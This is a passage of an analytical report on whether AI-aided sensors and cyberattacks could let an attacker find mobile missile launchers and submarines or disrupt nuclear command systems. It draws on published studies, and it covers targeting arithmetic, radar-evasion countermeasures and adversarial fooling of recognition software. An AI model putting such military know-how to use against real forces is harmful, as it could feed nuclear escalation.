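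Their point about silos is out of date because China has since built hundreds, but their point about sensors still holds. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise treats mobile missiles and the means of finding them as two systems that evolve together, so better sensors alone don't show which side is ahead. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but expected rich countries to manage them better than poor ones.

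### From a million vehicles to a target

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, and track that same vehicle as it turns, stops and passes others. To strike it, the attacker has to get a weapon to where the launcher will be when the weapon arrives.

Machine learning speeds up detection and identification the most, because software can search images of a whole country while analysts are looking at one district. *The Future of Intelligence*, an opinion article in the security publication The Cipher Brief, predicts that a detection by one satellite will automatically direct other sensors to the spot. Machine learning can also help with tracking, by matching a radar return to a later photograph or predicting which road a driver will take, but it does not shorten a missile's flight.

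Identifying mobile launchers is harder than a detector's accuracy score suggests, because other vehicles vastly outnumber them. Suppose a country has a million vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. A detector with 99 per cent sensitivity would flag 99 of the launchers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would also flag about 1,000 lorries, cranes, buses and other vehicles. Only about one in eleven flagged vehicles would be a launcher. Sending two warheads at each flagged vehicle would take about 2,200 warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

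The list is still very useful because the software has cut a million vehicles to about 1,100, and a hundred analysts could check eleven each in a few minutes. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would leave 98 launchers and one false alarm. But the attacker would then miss two launchers instead of one, since each extra test also rejects some real launchers.

The side hiding its launchers can also increase the number of false alarms. It usually does this by building decoys, but it can also disguise the launchers as ordinary vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) describes a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked from outside like a common articulated lorry, of which the Soviet Union had hundreds of thousands. Even the sharpest satellite photograph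 would not have shown the difference, so no software working only from photographs could have distinguished the launchers from the lorries.

However, an attacker can narrow the search in peacetime. Press, citing Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's history of Cold War intelligence, describes how the United States has hunted mobile targets. It learns the routes, hiding places and radio habits of the other side's crews, puts sensors where they have to pass, and practises following them during their exercises. If analysts know that a regiment uses only forty sites, they have far fewer than a million vehicles to consider. Press thinks arms-control advocates are wrong to assess each new sensor on its own, because attackers use many together.

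Wartime experience is less encouraging for forces trying to find mobile missiles. In 1991 the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's, even though it controlled the air and Iraq was a much weaker opponent than Russia or China. But the coalition's sensors were far worse than those armed forces have now, so its experience doesn't show how hard the task is today.

### How quickly an attacker loses a launcher

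An attacker who has correctly identified a mobile launcher can target it only while they know where it is. If the launcher travels at speed v and goes unseen for a time t, it could be anywhere within a distance vt of where it was last seen. The area to search is π(vt)², so doubling the time unseen quadruples the area.

Li Bin, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, used this reasoning to estimate how many warheads it would take to destroy China's road-mobile DF-31 missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), he assumed that the United States knew every launcher's position when it fired, that the launchers were already moving, and that the warheads arrived 14 minutes later from submarines 4,000 kilometres away. Each 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. China averaged 0.17 kilometres of suitable road per square kilometre, and the attacker had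 to cover all the road a launcher could have reached.

Destroying a launcher would take two warheads if it were moving at 20 kilometres an hour, the speed limit on China's poorest standard roads in hilly country. At 40 kilometres an hour, it would take eight warheads, or 16 where roads were very dense. At 90 kilometres an hour, which Li thought technically challenging for such a heavy vehicle, it would take 40 to 80.

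The table extends Li's middle case, in which a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour on average roads, to cover an attacker that lost sight of the launcher some time before firing.

| Time since last sighting, when the attacker fires | Area the launcher could be in when the warheads arrive | Warheads needed to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 km² | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 800 km² | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 2,700 km² | 80 |
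| 1 hour | 7,600 km² | 226 |
| 3 hours | 52,600 km² | about 1,550 |

These figures overstate how far a launcher is likely to get, because roads wind and crews do not always drive at full speed. But after a gap of even half an hour, a barrage has no realistic chance of destroying more than a few launchers, and the attacker has to search again.

Li concluded that mobility alone could not save China's launchers if the United States knew their positions. He assumed that China would have about 20 of them, while the United States had more than 3,000 warheads on submarines and land-based missiles. The numbers have since changed in China's favour. The United States now has 1,770 deployed warheads, including those for bombers. If China had 100 launchers on the road, attacking them with eight to sixteen warheads each would take 800 to 1,600 warheads, even with no gap in coverage. China has also built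 many more roads.

A longer missile flight makes a mobile launcher harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. They estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among roads or drive off them.

An attacker could update a missile in flight with the launcher's new position, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could block them or send false ones. An expert told Press that if enemies let their weapons take such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". Ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. So to exploit perfect tracking, an attacker would need either a huge number of warheads or new missiles.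 Conventional weapons already near the target, such as drones, would avoid the long flight, but they would first have to get deep into Russia or China.

### Watching from orbit

Satellites need radar to close the gaps in coverage, because cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have for about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. In one mode it produces detailed images of stationary objects. In another it detects moving vehicles from the slight change their motion causes in the frequency of the returning signal.

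In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that the constellation would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for twenty years, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Imaging it 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

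Li examined how a careful Chinese driver could evade a similar constellation of 21 satellites. The moving-target radar cannot detect vehicles directly below it, and it loses a vehicle that drives at right angles to its line of sight. This could hide a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to go a few hundred metres and mix with other traffic at a junction. Roadside obstacles help more. A launcher driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be visible from less than a quarter of the angles through which a satellite passes, and one on a road lined with trees would hardly be visible.

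The cheapest countermeasure in Li's study is a box with flat, slightly tilted sides that fits over the truck and reflects the radar beam away from the satellite. The 21 satellites could track a vehicle with a radar cross-section of 10 square metres. If the box cut that to 2 square metres, the United States would need 50 satellites. It would need 200 at 0.2 square metres and more than 2,000 at the theoretical limit of 0.01. Li did not build or test such a box, and the front of the truck would still reflect strongly.

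MacDonald, who had criticised Lieber and Press, later took the attacker's side in his 2021 MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, which simulated constellations of radar satellites and attacks on the forces of a peer and of a weaker state. He found that a system able to track launchers would need 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system, so he thought it unlikely to upset strategic stability.

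The cost estimates in these studies are the part most likely to be out of date. By late 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites. Each weighed 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million and could make out details as small as 25 centimetres. Launching one would cost little more than $100,000 at the price per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. A thousand such satellites would cost $5–10 billion to build. A constellation of that size is conceivable, since SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit in April 2024.

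But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large 2007 designs could. A hundred of them, costing $0.5–1 billion, would therefore match one large satellite that would have cost about $1 billion. Scanning a whole country has become cheaper, but nowhere near a hundred times cheaper. The big gain is that some satellite is overhead more often, which helps an attacker watch places it already cares about.

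Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently, but that a capable state should still be able to hide its launchers from them. They are less sure that such a state would trust its concealment enough not to build more weapons. *AI and ISR*, a post on an effective altruism forum, is more pessimistic. It suggests that a moderately sized constellation of radar satellites could almost continuously cover most of the areas where launchers might plausibly be. That may be right for North Korea, but for Russia or China it doesn't account for tree cover, road junctions and truck-mounted countermeasures, which make launchers harder to find and track.

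How well launchers hide also depends on their crews. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that most studies implicitly assume crews operate their launchers badly, and so greatly underestimate how hard tracking would be, even with several kinds of sensor working together. Press's account of Cold War practice suggests that hunters succeed because crews fall into habits. Both views can be right, since a crew that varies its routes, stays off the radio and knows when satellites pass is very hard to follow, while a tired or predictable one is easier to follow. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of crew Russia and China have.

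### What AI detection has done so far

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software to find targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon also had a secret programme to train software to spot when North Korea and others were preparing to launch missiles. The results of that programme are not public.

During the war in Ukraine, ICEYE's satellites collected data on Russian forces, training grounds and camps, according to Bingen's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Satellite images also helped Ukrainian forces follow Russian movements and plan strikes deep inside Russia. This shows that commercial radar is good enough for wartime targeting. But camps and convoys are much easier to find than a single launcher under trees, and an army does not have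 to find every camp or convoy.

The US Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Fetter and Sankaran consider the false confidence worse than the errors, because an officer who knew the true figure would not use the program.

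They also stress that an adversary can fool such software while knowing little about it. Researchers have trained a substitute model on the labels the target model gave to images, designed a misleading image to fool the substitute, and found that it often fooled the target too. China could attempt this without stealing an American detector, but it would have to guess what the detector was built to detect because it could not query it.

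Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers built between 2013 and 2021, and current systems are far better. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 warning that progress in deep learning was becoming economically unsustainable, but that warning has not come true. Press expects detectors to keep improving as they train on more recordings of launchers and submarines. This seems likely for launchers that behave the same way in war as in peacetime.

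Better models would still have trouble with camouflage that a state had saved for a war, because the attacker would have no examples of it to train them on. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, which was designed for a more advanced missile. The Americans needed eleven software changes to make Patriot work against them. They had time to make those changes because the war lasted weeks and each failure was survivable, whereas an attacker trying to destroy a nuclear force would have minutes.

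Even so, Press notes, AI sceptics accept that the officers who run nuclear forces will become less confident that their weapons can survive.

### Launchers in garrison

Most of the reasoning above applies to launchers that have left their bases. In peacetime many launchers sit in garrison, where an attacker needs only the garrisons' locations to target them, not a million images or a moving-target radar.

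Suppose a state parks 100 launchers in ordinary sheds at ten garrisons. An attacker could destroy the whole force with twenty warheads, two for each garrison. Once the launchers are out on the roads, destroying them would take 800 warheads in Li's middle case, even if the attacker knows where each one is. If the attacker does not know their locations, no number of warheads would be enough. Leaving the garrisons therefore turns a mobile force from one of the easiest land targets into one of the hardest.

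To avoid losing all their launchers at base, states can keep some in the field all the time. If ten of the hundred were always out, the twenty warheads would destroy ninety launchers, and the attacker would still have to find the other ten. Von Hippel thought in 2017 that Russia had made its mobile missiles less vulnerable by keeping a larger share of them in the field. Li suggested that China move a few launchers at a time in peacetime, under cloud cover and on routes out of the satellites' view, and store the warheads separately for safety. He thought this would be enough if the aim was to show that China could escape tracking.

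States can also harden the garrisons where they keep mobile launchers. In the exchange with Saperstein, Lieber and Press pointed out to Carr and MacDonald that many states keep mobile missiles and aircraft in hardened shelters. Accurate warheads threaten a sheltered launcher much as they threaten a missile in a silo.

North Korea protects its missile launchers by sheltering them underground and keeping their bases secret. It has more than 200 launchers for its shorter-range missiles, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026). CSIS found that the bases almost always include underground facilities for the launchers and are usually in mountains, often spread along narrow dead-end valleys. An attacker might be able to trap the launchers without destroying a tunnel, by burying the entrance or blocking the only road out, but it would have to know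 about the base. Using open sources, CSIS has identified about 15 to 20 operating or abandoned missile bases that North Korea has never declared, and nobody outside the country can say whether there are more.

The number of launchers is uncertain too. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles deployed. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found this surprisingly low, because the country appeared to have 17 to 21 complete launchers for them and to be producing at least 27 more. Even in a country far smaller than Russia or China, a detector that finds ten launchers may have found all of them or only about half.

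When launchers stay at their bases until a crisis, AI would be used to detect whether they are about to leave rather than to find them. Watching a few dozen known gates for fuel trucks, extra guards or open shelter doors is much easier for software than searching a country, because it doesn't require unbroken coverage and the software can learn from years of ordinary days. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker able to see such preparations might think it had a brief chance to strike before the launchers scattered. That chance could arise even with sensors far too poor to track a single launcher on the road.

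## Concealment at sea: ballistic-missile submarines

A missile submarine in port is as exposed as a launcher in its garrison. NTI's *Submarine Detection and Monitoring*, a guide to open-source methods, includes commercial satellite photographs of five of China's Jin-class missile submarines on one day in November 2018, three at a naval base and two in a shipyard. Once a submarine leaves port and dives, it is much harder to find than a launcher on land, because there is no road network to narrow the search and most sensors reach only a few kilometres through water.

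AI is improving the analysis of underwater sound, but published measurements and calculations give little reason to expect that a navy will soon be able to track every missile submarine in the open ocean. Submarines that stay close to home depend more on other forces for protection, and a state with only one boat at sea has no other boat there to fall back on if an enemy finds it.

### Why submarines are hard to find

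American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Tom Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), the most detailed recent public study of whether such submarines can survive. Their missiles fly about 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines never need to approach an enemy's coast. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and mostly stay in defended seas near home, called bastions. Stefanick estimates that each country's bastions cover roughly 3 million square kilometres.

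Seawater absorbs radar and most radio waves, and light fades near the surface, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Low-frequency sound travels far, but how much it bends and weakens depends on the water's temperature, its depth and the shape of the seabed. Ships, waves and animals add background noise. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, that noise varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming seas are changing how sound travels, and so how well navies can detect submarines.

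Designers also isolate a submarine's machinery from its hull and shape its propeller to make less noise. These measures make submarines so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit to the Pacific. An array of microphones towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large array on the seabed would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. The seabed array might detect a fast submarine, which makes more noise, at up to 90 kilometres, but missile submarines do not need to travel fast.

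### From one detection to a whole fleet

A disarming strike requires tracking every ballistic-missile submarine at sea at the same time, until the weapons arrive, so a chance detection of one boat at one moment is not enough.

Even the first detection is a matter of chance, because a moving submarine can wander into water that the searchers have already covered. If T is the time they would need to sweep the whole area once, the standard formula for the chance of finding the submarine within a time t is:

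chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/T)

After one full sweep the chance is 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long, and reaching 99 per cent more than four times.

Stefanick applies this to five missile submarines in a Russian or Chinese bastion. Each patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search each area at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect everything within 10 kilometres and never have a false alarm. One sweep takes 63 days. The chance that they have found all five boats is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days. These assumptions favour the attacker, who knows where each patrol area is and meets no resistance. The American patrol areas are about ten times larger, so a search there would take about ten times as long.

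The attacker must also keep following the first boat it finds, perhaps for months, while it looks for the last. A pursuer that only listens learns the direction of a sound but not its distance, so it has to manoeuvre to work that out. This usually means moving faster than the submarine it is following while staying too quiet to be heard. Stefanick doubts that American submarines can still do this reliably against the newest Russian and Chinese boats.

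### What each sensor can detect

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Machine learning can help separate this noise from the background and identify the type of vessel. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, assessed quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He called the gain evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick found that neural networks did best when engineers combined them with models of ocean physics, but that they still performed worse as the signal weakened relative to the noise. A better model can extract more from a faint recording, but the recording contains limited information.

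Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it also works against a silent submarine. But the pulse travels only one way to reach the submarine, while the echo must also travel back, so the submarine's crew can hear the searcher from much farther away than the searcher can detect them. This disadvantage matters less to a navy guarding its own waters, which can put loud transmitters in one place and silent receivers in others. AI could help tell a submarine's echo from those of rocks and fish, and choose which transmitter to use next.

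Magnetic detectors measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive has only 2.2 times the range. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT thesis (Coy, 2025), examines detectors that use quantum effects. Navies already have some, and the maker of one current model advertises a range of 1,200 metres. Coy puts the upper limit for near-term detectors at about 10 kilometres, if nothing else disturbs the magnetic field. In one airborne study, random fluctuations remained after the researchers had filtered out noise. By Coy's formula, fluctuations of that size would cut the 10-kilometre range to about 3 kilometres. Coy suggests that machine learning could remove more of the noise.

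The table shows how many magnetic detectors it would take to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean if their circles of coverage did not overlap. In practice they would have to overlap, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Detection range | Basis | Detectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | Maker's figure for a current model | 2.2 million |
| 6 km | Claim for new quantum detectors | 88,000 |
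| 10 km | Coy's upper limit | 32,000 |

Radar satellites might detect a submarine by its wake, which can spread upwards and alter the waves at the surface. American and Soviet scientists have studied this since the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, the chance of seeing a wake drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. AI could search far more radar images for faint wakes, but a more sensitive search would also produce more false alarms from natural patterns.

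Lidar measures laser light reflected from objects under the water. Clouds block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait, for instance, 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. Water also weakens the light on its way down and back. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass, which would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* bases its projection for lidar on Guanlan, a planned Chinese ocean-science mission, not on a satellite that has found a submarine. AI could pick out weak reflections in clear weather but could not make up for several hours of cloud.

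Uncrewed underwater vehicles can carry sonar or magnetic detectors close to a submarine. AI would let them search, avoid obstacles and choose their own routes, but their energy supply would still limit how long they could follow it. A Chinese study calculated that a large vehicle with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or 560 kilometres at 19. It could therefore pursue a submarine for about twelve days at the lower speed or a little over one day at the higher speed, while missile submarines stay at sea for months.

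Few of these figures come from trials at sea, because navies keep such results secret. Public research from 2025 and 2026 relies mostly on physics, simulations and manufacturers' specifications. A secret breakthrough is therefore possible, though it would have to overcome the same physical limits.

### The case for transparent oceans

Forecasts that submarines will lose their cover date back to at least 2015, when the US think tank CSBA warned that detection methods that do not depend on noise could make submarine operations far riskier. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study looking ahead to the 2050s, forecast that the oceans would become broadly transparent. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which shares an author with that study, described missile submarines' advantages as "likely to evaporate". David Stupples, of City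 St George's, University of London, argued in 2025 that AI, drones and new sensors would leave submarines few places to hide. According to Asia Times, he thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

Every submarine disturbs its surroundings in some way, but sensors must be close enough to measure the disturbance. In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Baker (2024) expects uncrewed vehicles to provide those sensors. To follow a submarine in relays, each vehicle must be able to call a replacement wherever the submarine goes. Stefanick assumes that the vehicles could signal quietly over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. At that range, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 vehicles on station, with many more in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries would reduce the number in transit but not the number on station, which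 depends on their communication range. AI-driven research might make the vehicles much cheaper, but the submarines' owner would probably notice a deployment of that size.

Next, AI has to turn weak signals into reliable tracks. Combining recordings from many sensors can help. If 100 sensors record the same submarine and each has its own unrelated noise, averaging their recordings reduces the noise to a tenth while leaving the signal unchanged. But the sensors must all be within range of the submarine, and in the open ocean even two would seldom be close enough. Their noise may also be related, since a passing tanker would affect every microphone nearby.

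False alarms complicate the search for submarines, as they do the search for launchers on land. If 100,000 sensors each check for a submarine once a minute, they make 144 million checks a day. An error rate of one in a million would produce 144 false contacts a day, perhaps ten or more for every real submarine at sea. Software can discard contacts that do not form a plausible path, but Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power.

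The data also have to reach a computer. A sensor can send a short report of a detection, but that leaves out the faint evidence that fusion depends on. Sending the raw recordings preserves that evidence but needs far more bandwidth, and radio hardly works under water. Near a friendly coast, cables can carry the recordings. In mid-ocean, a vehicle would have to surface or transmit sound, and either could reveal it.

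Finally, the search can succeed only if the other side fails to counter it. A navy can play a recording of one of its submarines through an underwater loudspeaker, jam the searcher's sensors or cut the searcher's cables. Russia has advertised an uncrewed decoy, the Surrogat-V, which imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres. Generative AI could make false sounds more varied, although Stefanick thinks this would be only a modest improvement because simple recordings already work well.

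An attack submarine searching defended home waters is also in danger, because the longer it searches, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If the defender would find an intruder after 30 days on average, and the intruder would find a missile submarine after 63, the defender has about a two-thirds chance of finding the intruder first. China and Russia are installing seabed sensors in their bastions, and both have large stocks of mines. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Intelligentized Naval Mines and U.S. Subsea Access in the Paracel Islands* (2026) describes Chinese interest in seabed mines that could choose their own targets, but these are still only a concept.

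The same sensors make it easier for a navy to detect submarines near the coast it controls. Chinese articles have claimed that a layered network could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, replied that this would take many connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound, Asia Times reports. China is more likely to achieve this near its own shores, where American attack submarines would operate, than in the distant waters where American missile submarines patrol. If eight missile submarines each had an independent 5 per cent chance of survival, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that at least one survived. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single boat can carry up to 200 warheads.

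### Stefanick's forecast and what it assumes

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He considers American boats at sea "essentially invulnerable now". He makes a weaker claim about Russia and China, expecting them to keep some survivable boats because navies can protect submarines near home faster and more cheaply than a distant enemy can hunt them.

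In making this forecast, Stefanick assumes that the boats can get safely from port to deep water, and that the United States, Russia and China will improve their sensors and software at roughly the same pace. He also assumes that Russia and China will keep enough control of the air and sea above their bastions to drive off ships and aircraft, and that each state will spend what it needs to on countermeasures.

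The assumption of similar progress is the one AI could most easily upset, by giving one country a lead of several years. Stefanick's discussion of AI also reflects the neural networks of about 2023, and models have improved greatly since. This weakens his arguments about software more than those about range, cloud cover and battery life.

His search calculations suit a long crisis or war in which the submarines are already at sea. The blogger pimpale imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, in the mid-2030s, when most of the fleet would be in port and the attacker would have to locate only a handful of boats. But a boat already on patrol is no easier to find in peacetime. The attacker would do best to follow each boat from the moment it left port, as the United States once came close to doing. Stefanick also considers this the most plausible way to threaten a fleet.

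### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet boats were louder than American ones and had to reach the open Atlantic through narrow waters, most famously the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American attack submarines could wait near the ports or along these routes, rather than search at random, and then follow a boat throughout its patrol.

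David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that each Soviet missile submarine at sea had an American attack submarine with it, and that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said he was confident the navy could do serious damage to the force at very short notice. Although this is the recollection of one side's commander and was never tested in war, it is strong evidence that missile submarines are not inherently safe. A state that falls behind in making its submarines quiet can lose most of their deterrent value even when they are at sea.

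According to CIA assessments from the early 1970s that Stefanick cites, the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its submarines and expected to confront Western boats along the exit routes. It could also search behind its own submarines for followers, which analysts called "delousing". Later in the Cold War, it kept its missile submarines in bastions guarded by ships, aircraft and attack submarines. The American Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for attack submarines to hunt them there.

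The United States would find it harder to repeat this today. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022. Stefanick's two searches would take 20 of those, or 40 per cent, and the navy would also need them to protect aircraft carriers or defend Taiwan. In 2021 an American general said Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and Russia's latest missile submarines are only slightly louder than those.

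China's boats are probably more vulnerable. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, though newer versions are thought to be quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted attack submarines to follow every one from the start of its patrol. There will be more boats to follow, because China is partway through what Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War.

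### When only one boat is at sea

Britain's deterrent depends on the one missile submarine it normally has on patrol. An attacker that destroyed the other three in port would have to find only that one. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of tracking any given boat, including Britain's, would have a 17 per cent chance of tracking eight American boats at once.

The British boat still benefits from the size of the ocean. Suppose it patrols somewhere in 10 million square kilometres, and ten enemy attack submarines search for it under Stefanick's assumptions. With a detection range of 10 kilometres, they have about a 51 per cent chance of finding it during a 150-day patrol. With a range of 1 kilometre, which is more realistic against a very quiet boat, the chance is 7 per cent. If they found it, they would then have to trail it until the attack.

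Better passive sonar would therefore matter much more to Britain than to the United States. Doubling its range from 1 to 2 kilometres would nearly double the chance of finding the British boat, to 13 per cent. If the enemy had a 13 per cent chance of finding each of eight American boats, its chance of finding them all would still be less than one in ten million.

An enemy attack submarine could avoid the long search by waiting outside the port. All of Britain's missile submarines leave from one base in Scotland, so its crew would know where to wait. The Royal Navy also knows where to look for it, and can concentrate ships, aircraft and seabed sensors there. But the navy has to detect any follower every time a missile submarine leaves, because missing one would put Britain's entire force at sea at risk.

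## Attacks on command, warning and shared military infrastructure

Even an undetectable submarine cannot retaliate if its crew never receives the order. An attacker might therefore strike the victim's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to block or delay that order. Strategists call such a strike decapitation when it targets the country's leaders.

A strike on command systems mostly gains the attacker time, which it has to use to destroy the weapons themselves. A missile that has lost contact with its commanders still works, and its crew can fire it once someone restores the link or finds another.

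The command network may be easier to attack than the weapons. Press (2019) estimates in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets among its missiles, submarines and bombers. Most other nuclear states have less money to spend on mobile command posts and backup communication links.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3. By 2026, AI models had become very good at attacking ordinary computer networks. This probably makes it easier to spy on a nuclear command network or disrupt parts of it, but a lasting shutdown of a major power's whole network remains unlikely. An attack on equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share may be more dangerous, because the victim could mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike.

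### What an order to retaliate depends on

The American NC3 network has more than 150 systems, Lalwani said on the same podcast. Besides the warning satellites and radars, it includes sensors that detect nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and communication stations on the ground and in space. These systems need electricity, software, spare parts and trained people, and private companies supply much of this.

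AI would make little difference to some of these systems. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, so an attacker may know exactly where they are and still be unable to destroy them. Airborne command posts are hard to track from the ground because the Earth's curvature hides them from distant radars. Satellites are more exposed. Fetter and Sankaran note that states have traditionally relied on a few early-warning and communication satellites in very high orbits.

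A network of 150 systems can have only a few dozen critical sites, because several systems may share a building, a power supply or a piece of software. A president therefore has fewer than 150 separate ways to send an order. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that centralised command sites make a network more efficient but can give states an incentive to escalate deliberately. It also argues that complex networks, and networks shared with conventional forces, increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a state escalates a conflict without expecting to.

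Some states have also prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to have been destroyed. With such arrangements in place, an attacker could disable a country's leadership and still suffer a nuclear response.

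### Blocking, delaying, deceiving and creating doubt

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton (2020) considers a cyber "kill switch" that permanently shuts down an adversary's command network fanciful. Given enough time, he argues, a state could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to use its weapons, and some states may have prepared them in advance. He thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at most, and that real cyber weapons would probably do less.

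Even a short delay can cause a state to lose weapons that have to launch quickly. Suppose a state plans to launch its silo missiles on warning of an attack that takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the alert reaches the leader after 4 minutes, the leader decides in 10 and the crews need another 5, the missiles leave after 19 minutes, with 11 to spare. If a cyberattack held up the order for 12 minutes, the state could lose its whole silo force. The same delay would hardly matter to a submarine on patrol, which can wait hours or days to launch.

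Delays would probably also vary across the force, because the links to silos, submarines and bombers use different equipment. Retaliatory weapons would then arrive in small groups instead of all at once, which, as Acton points out, would make missile defence somewhat easier.

An attacker could corrupt the warning of an attack instead of the order to respond. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, also showed the plant's operators normal readings while the machines failed. Similar software in an early-warning network might hide a real attack for several minutes. The victim would recognize the bombing of a radar as the start of an attack, but might mistake a screen blanked by malware for a fault. Making the network display a false attack would be far riskier for the intruder, since the victim might launch in response.

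An attacker may not need to break into a system to create doubt. One of the 32 specialists interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) said that "you don't have to touch a system to attack it". Forged recordings of trusted people, or false reports that some units were unready or disloyal, could make a president doubt that the forces would obey an order.

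Acton describes how a government could reach the same state without anyone deceiving it. A sophisticated cyberattack might show no sign until a leader tried to launch. A government that believes its enemy could carry out such an attack can therefore rationally suspect one when none has occurred, and may blame an ageing computer's failure on the enemy. A false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when none arrive, but no similar event would show that a suspected intruder was never there.

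Doubt about whether a command network will work leaves a country's weapons intact, but its effect on the country's leader is unpredictable. The leader might hesitate to retaliate, which would help an attacker, or might want to fire while the network still seemed to work.

### What AI could do in cyberspace by 2026

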